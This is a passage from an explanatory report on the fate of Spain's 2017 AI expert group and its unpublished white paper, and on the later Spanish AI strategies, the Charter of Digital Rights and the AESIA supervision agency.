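The experts' six months ended on 14 May 2018, and Congress removed Rajoy on 1 June. His Socialist successor, Pedro Sánchez, reorganised the ministries by decree on 6 June. He abolished the Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda and moved SESIAD, under the same name, to a Ministry of Economy and Business headed by Nadia Calviño.

On Calviño's proposal, the cabinet gave Lassalle's post to Francisco Polo. He had founded Actuable, an online petition site that later merged with Change.org, and was the Socialist party's secretary for entrepreneurship, science and innovation, according to Digital AV Magazine's *Francisco de Paula Polo, nuevo Secretario de Estado*. The article listed 5G, broadband, broadcasting and spectrum among his responsibilities and named the 3.6–3.8 GHz auction as one of his first tasks. It did not mention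 artificial intelligence, but the magazine is a trade publication for the audiovisual industry.

### Was the white paper finished?

No published version of the white paper has been found, nor any announcement that the government had received or dropped it, any parliamentary question about it, or any later account of the group by Lassalle. The remaining evidence is two members' remarks and a notice for an event, all from the last weeks of 2018.

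The paper was still unpublished in December, more than four months after the planned date of 31 July. The clearest evidence for this is Nuria Oliver's interview with elDiario.es.

Andrés Pedreño's remark is harder to interpret. At an ÉTNOR foundation seminar on 30 November about how digitalisation was affecting business and society, he said he knew the subject well because "before creating the White Paper" he and others had studied everything published on it, from China to the United States. This could mean that the experts had written the paper, or only that they had done the reading for it. He did not name the group either, though it is the obvious candidate.

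The Valencia science park's event notice mentions a draft, but it is unknown whether the draft was complete, whether all nine members had agreed to it, or whether anyone gave it to the ministry.

Pedreño's talk also suggests that the nine may have disagreed about what mattered most. He accepted that the ethics of algorithms was important, but thought the debate would be sterile unless Spain built a digital economy of its own. He believed the country's many corruption cases had left it obsessed with the ethics of algorithms when it should have been obsessed with having a strong economy. He complained that a company needed an economist, a technologist and a lawyer to deal with the data protection law, and that no small firm could afford all three. He wanted a national strategy that began with education and talent, including computational thinking from primary school.

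Oliver's emphasis was different. She later proposed a framework for governing AI based on principles such as fairness, human autonomy and accountability. She also wanted developers to follow an ethical code set by the organisations they worked for, which is close to the companies' code the ministry had planned in 2017. The two positions are compatible, and there is no sign that such differences delayed the drafting.

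AlgorithmWatch's January 2019 chapter on the country, Karma Peiró's *Spain*, describes the five pillars of the Digital Strategy for a Smart Spain but omits the experts and their white paper, even though Lorena Jaume-Palasí had co-founded AlgorithmWatch. The omission is weak evidence that the work had been abandoned, because Peiró was probably relying on documents from 2017 and so would have missed any later news about the group. She wrote that the Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda was "currently developing" the strategy, seven months after Sánchez had abolished that ministry.

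### Did the change of government end it?

The experts had already missed their deadline when Rajoy lost office, but a delay until 31 July would have been normal for an official report. If he had remained prime minister, the white paper would probably have come out in the summer or autumn of 2018.

It is less clear why the report did not come out under Sánchez, since SESIAD survived the reorganisation and could still have published it. Polo's team carried on with other unfinished business, including the spectrum auction and the broadband grants. Routine staffing also continued. The old ministry had advertised a telecommunications post in SESIAD in mid-May, and the economy ministry filled it in July through BOE's *Resolución de 20 de julio de 2018, de la Subsecretaría* (2018).

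The auction and the grants had formal rules, though, and companies were waiting for the results. The white paper's only known basis was a press release, so the new government could leave it unpublished without breaking any rule. Lassalle, who had chosen the experts, had left. The paper was also supposed to feed into Rajoy's digital strategy, which the new government had no obvious reason to finish, and to lead to two codes that it would have had to promote.

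The most likely explanation is therefore that the new government inherited a late project and did not take it up. No document records such a decision, and the experts may have failed to finish. They had demanding jobs elsewhere and no announced staff. Oliver said the work had been well on track, but she was one of the people responsible for it.

### A new start at the Ministry of Science

The new government began its own work on AI in late 2018, in a different ministry. The Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities worked with a group of experts, officially named the Artificial Intelligence Working Group (GTIA), on a strategy for research, development and innovation in AI.

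In April 2018 the European Commission proposed coordinating member states' AI strategies, and in December it asked governments to finish their national ones by the summer of 2019. *Spanish RDI strategy in AI*, the English version of the Spanish ministry's strategy, cites the EU's 2019 deadline and presents the strategy as the core of Spain's research contribution to the European plan.

Pedro Duque, the science minister, presented the strategy in Granada on 4 March 2019, and Sánchez spoke at the event. The strategy had six priorities and seven recommendations, one of them on ethics. According to eSmartCity (2019), Duque's priorities included an organisational structure for AI research, better knowledge transfer, and training across disciplines. Those subjects were largely missing from the 2017 mandate, which overlapped with the strategy mainly on ethics.

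The document covered only research, development and innovation, so it was also not a full national strategy. Eleven ministries were to help draft the broader strategy, two more than were in the interministerial group Lassalle had chaired.

The science ministry did not present the Spanish text, *Estrategia española de I+D+I en Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), as a continuation of the 2017 work. The document lists the ministry's secretariat for science policy coordination and the GTIA as its authors, but this does not rule out that someone involved had seen the earlier draft.

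### The Elcano Institute's objection

In June 2019 the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, criticised how the government was preparing the national AI strategy. *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial* (Arteaga and Ortega, 2019), which drew on discussions with academics, officials and company representatives, argued that a strategy made only inside government could not count as "national", because AI affects the whole of society and much of the expertise lies outside the state.

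Arteaga and Ortega based their argument partly on how earlier Spanish strategies had been written. Officials agreed a text among themselves before showing it to outsiders, when it was very hard to change anything but the form. Arteaga and Ortega wanted companies, universities and civil society to help design the AI strategy, and then to help carry it out, evaluate it and revise it. They thought such a network would make AI policy more durable, "especially in situations of political or budgetary instability".

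Elcano's objection was not entirely fair to the Ministry of Science, which had brought in outside experts and whose minister said he wanted private participation. It applied better to the next stage, when an interministerial group was preparing the national strategy. Lassalle's approach had one merit in this respect, because he had asked outsiders to write the recommendations before the government fixed its policy, and SESIAD had consulted the public on a draft structure. But nine people chosen by a ministry fell far short of the broad participation Elcano had in mind. They also depended on a single department, and their project disappeared from view when the department's leadership changed.

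The institute also proposed that the prime minister's office provide the political impetus, with a high commissioner or similar figure in charge. It called for public and private investment in AI of about €200 million a year within three to five years.

### The national strategy and the supervision agency

Spain missed the 2019 target for its national strategy. Two general elections that year and the pandemic the next year probably caused much of the delay. The government presented the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, known as ENIA, on 2 December 2020, two and a half years after Lassalle left office.

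ENIA came with €600 million of public investment for 2021–2023, according to Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2021), a written answer to a member of Congress. A separate public-private fund, Next Tech, was to add to that. The public money alone averaged €200 million a year, matching the Elcano target for public and private investment combined.

The government approved another AI strategy on 14 May 2024, six years after the experts' deadline. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) started work the following month, according to La Moncloa's *Meeting of the International Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024). The advisory council was a new panel of foreign and Spanish specialists advising the digital ministry. Its members in 2025 included the philosophers Luciano Floridi of Yale and Carissa Véliz of Oxford (Ministerio para la Transformación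 Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025).

### Which of the planned documents reappeared?

Later governments covered some of the subjects of the planned white paper and codes in other forms.

| Planned in November 2017 | Nearest later equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| White paper on the social, legal and ethical implications of AI | ENIA, 2020 | A government programme with a budget instead of recommendations from independent experts |
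| Assessment of data use in public administration and companies | The description of Spanish AI in the 2019 research strategy | Concerned with the state of research |
| Ethical code on data use in public administration | Charter of Digital Rights, 2021 | Sets out people's rights in general and is not a code for officials |
| Code of good practice for companies | AESIA, 2024 | A public supervisor instead of a code |

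The charter is the closest match on ethics. It covers freedom from discrimination by algorithms and a right not to be profiled, according to Innovaspain's *Anuario de la Innovación en España*. Both would have been natural subjects for the code on public administration. But the charter has a clearer link to Lassalle's other panel, on digital rights, because most of that panel's members advised on the charter.

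AESIA is a bigger departure from the ministry's approach in 2017, when it expected to guide companies through good practice. By 2024 Spain had this agency to supervise AI, as the EU's AI Act required of member states. A code drafted in 2018 might have prepared companies for those rules, but binding law would have replaced much of it.

No later policy document is known to cite the 2017 group, and covering similar subjects is poor evidence of its influence, because algorithmic bias and the use of personal data were common concerns for governments by 2020. In a paper on ENIA published by the economics foundation Fedea (2022), Miguel Valle del Olmo, then deputy director-general for AI, described a wave of national strategies that began in 2017. He attributed its spread within the EU partly to the European institutions, including the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. Spain would have faced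 the same pressure to write a strategy even if Lassalle had never appointed the group.

### Where the people went

Valle del Olmo is an example of continuity in the department's staff, since he already worked in SESIAD's telecommunications directorate before he filled the SESIAD vacancy of July 2018. His new job was to coordinate work on networks and operators, so it does not connect ENIA with the white paper.

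Of the nine experts, Asunción Gómez Pérez has the clearest later role in government AI policy. She spoke at the launch of the research strategy in Granada, as did Ramón López de Mántaras, whom SESIAD had invited to its AI debate the previous May. In April 2026 she joined the advisory committee of AESIA's new "ideas laboratory". The full list in AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026) includes none of the other eight.

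She had directed the AI department at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and was an obvious person to consult on research, so her presence is easy to explain without the 2017 group. She could have brought ideas from the white paper into the later work, but there is no record that she did.

Oliver became director of ELLIS Alicante, a foundation for research on human-centred AI, and an observatory under the government's digital ministry published her book *Inteligencia artificial, naturalmente*, according to Fundación Banco Santander's *Inteligencia Artificial & Pensamiento Crítico*. Pedreño co-wrote a book on Europe and AI. No later role in Spanish AI policy is known for Elena Alfaro, Elena Gil, Jaume-Palasí, Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Javier Plaza or Eduardo Vázquez. Some may have had one, because governments set up several advisory bodies in these years and the available membership lists are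 incomplete.

AESIA's committee also includes Ofelia Tejerina, who sat on the digital rights panel and now represents the same internet users' association. The committee therefore has one former member from each of Lassalle's two panels.

The committee is much broader than the 2017 expert group. Nine of its 27 members are academics. The two largest trade union confederations, a consumer federation and the data protection agency have seats, which none of them had in 2017. Five associations represent business, whereas Lassalle had appointed employees of three large companies to the expert group. The associations give smaller firms at least an indirect voice, though they are also there to lobby for their members.

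The committee's task is different too. *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) lists the four subjects AESIA chose for its first year: the effects of AI on women's image and dignity, disinformation, children's safety, and employment. The members are to discuss these and propose initiatives to AESIA, whereas the 2017 experts had no such agency to advise.
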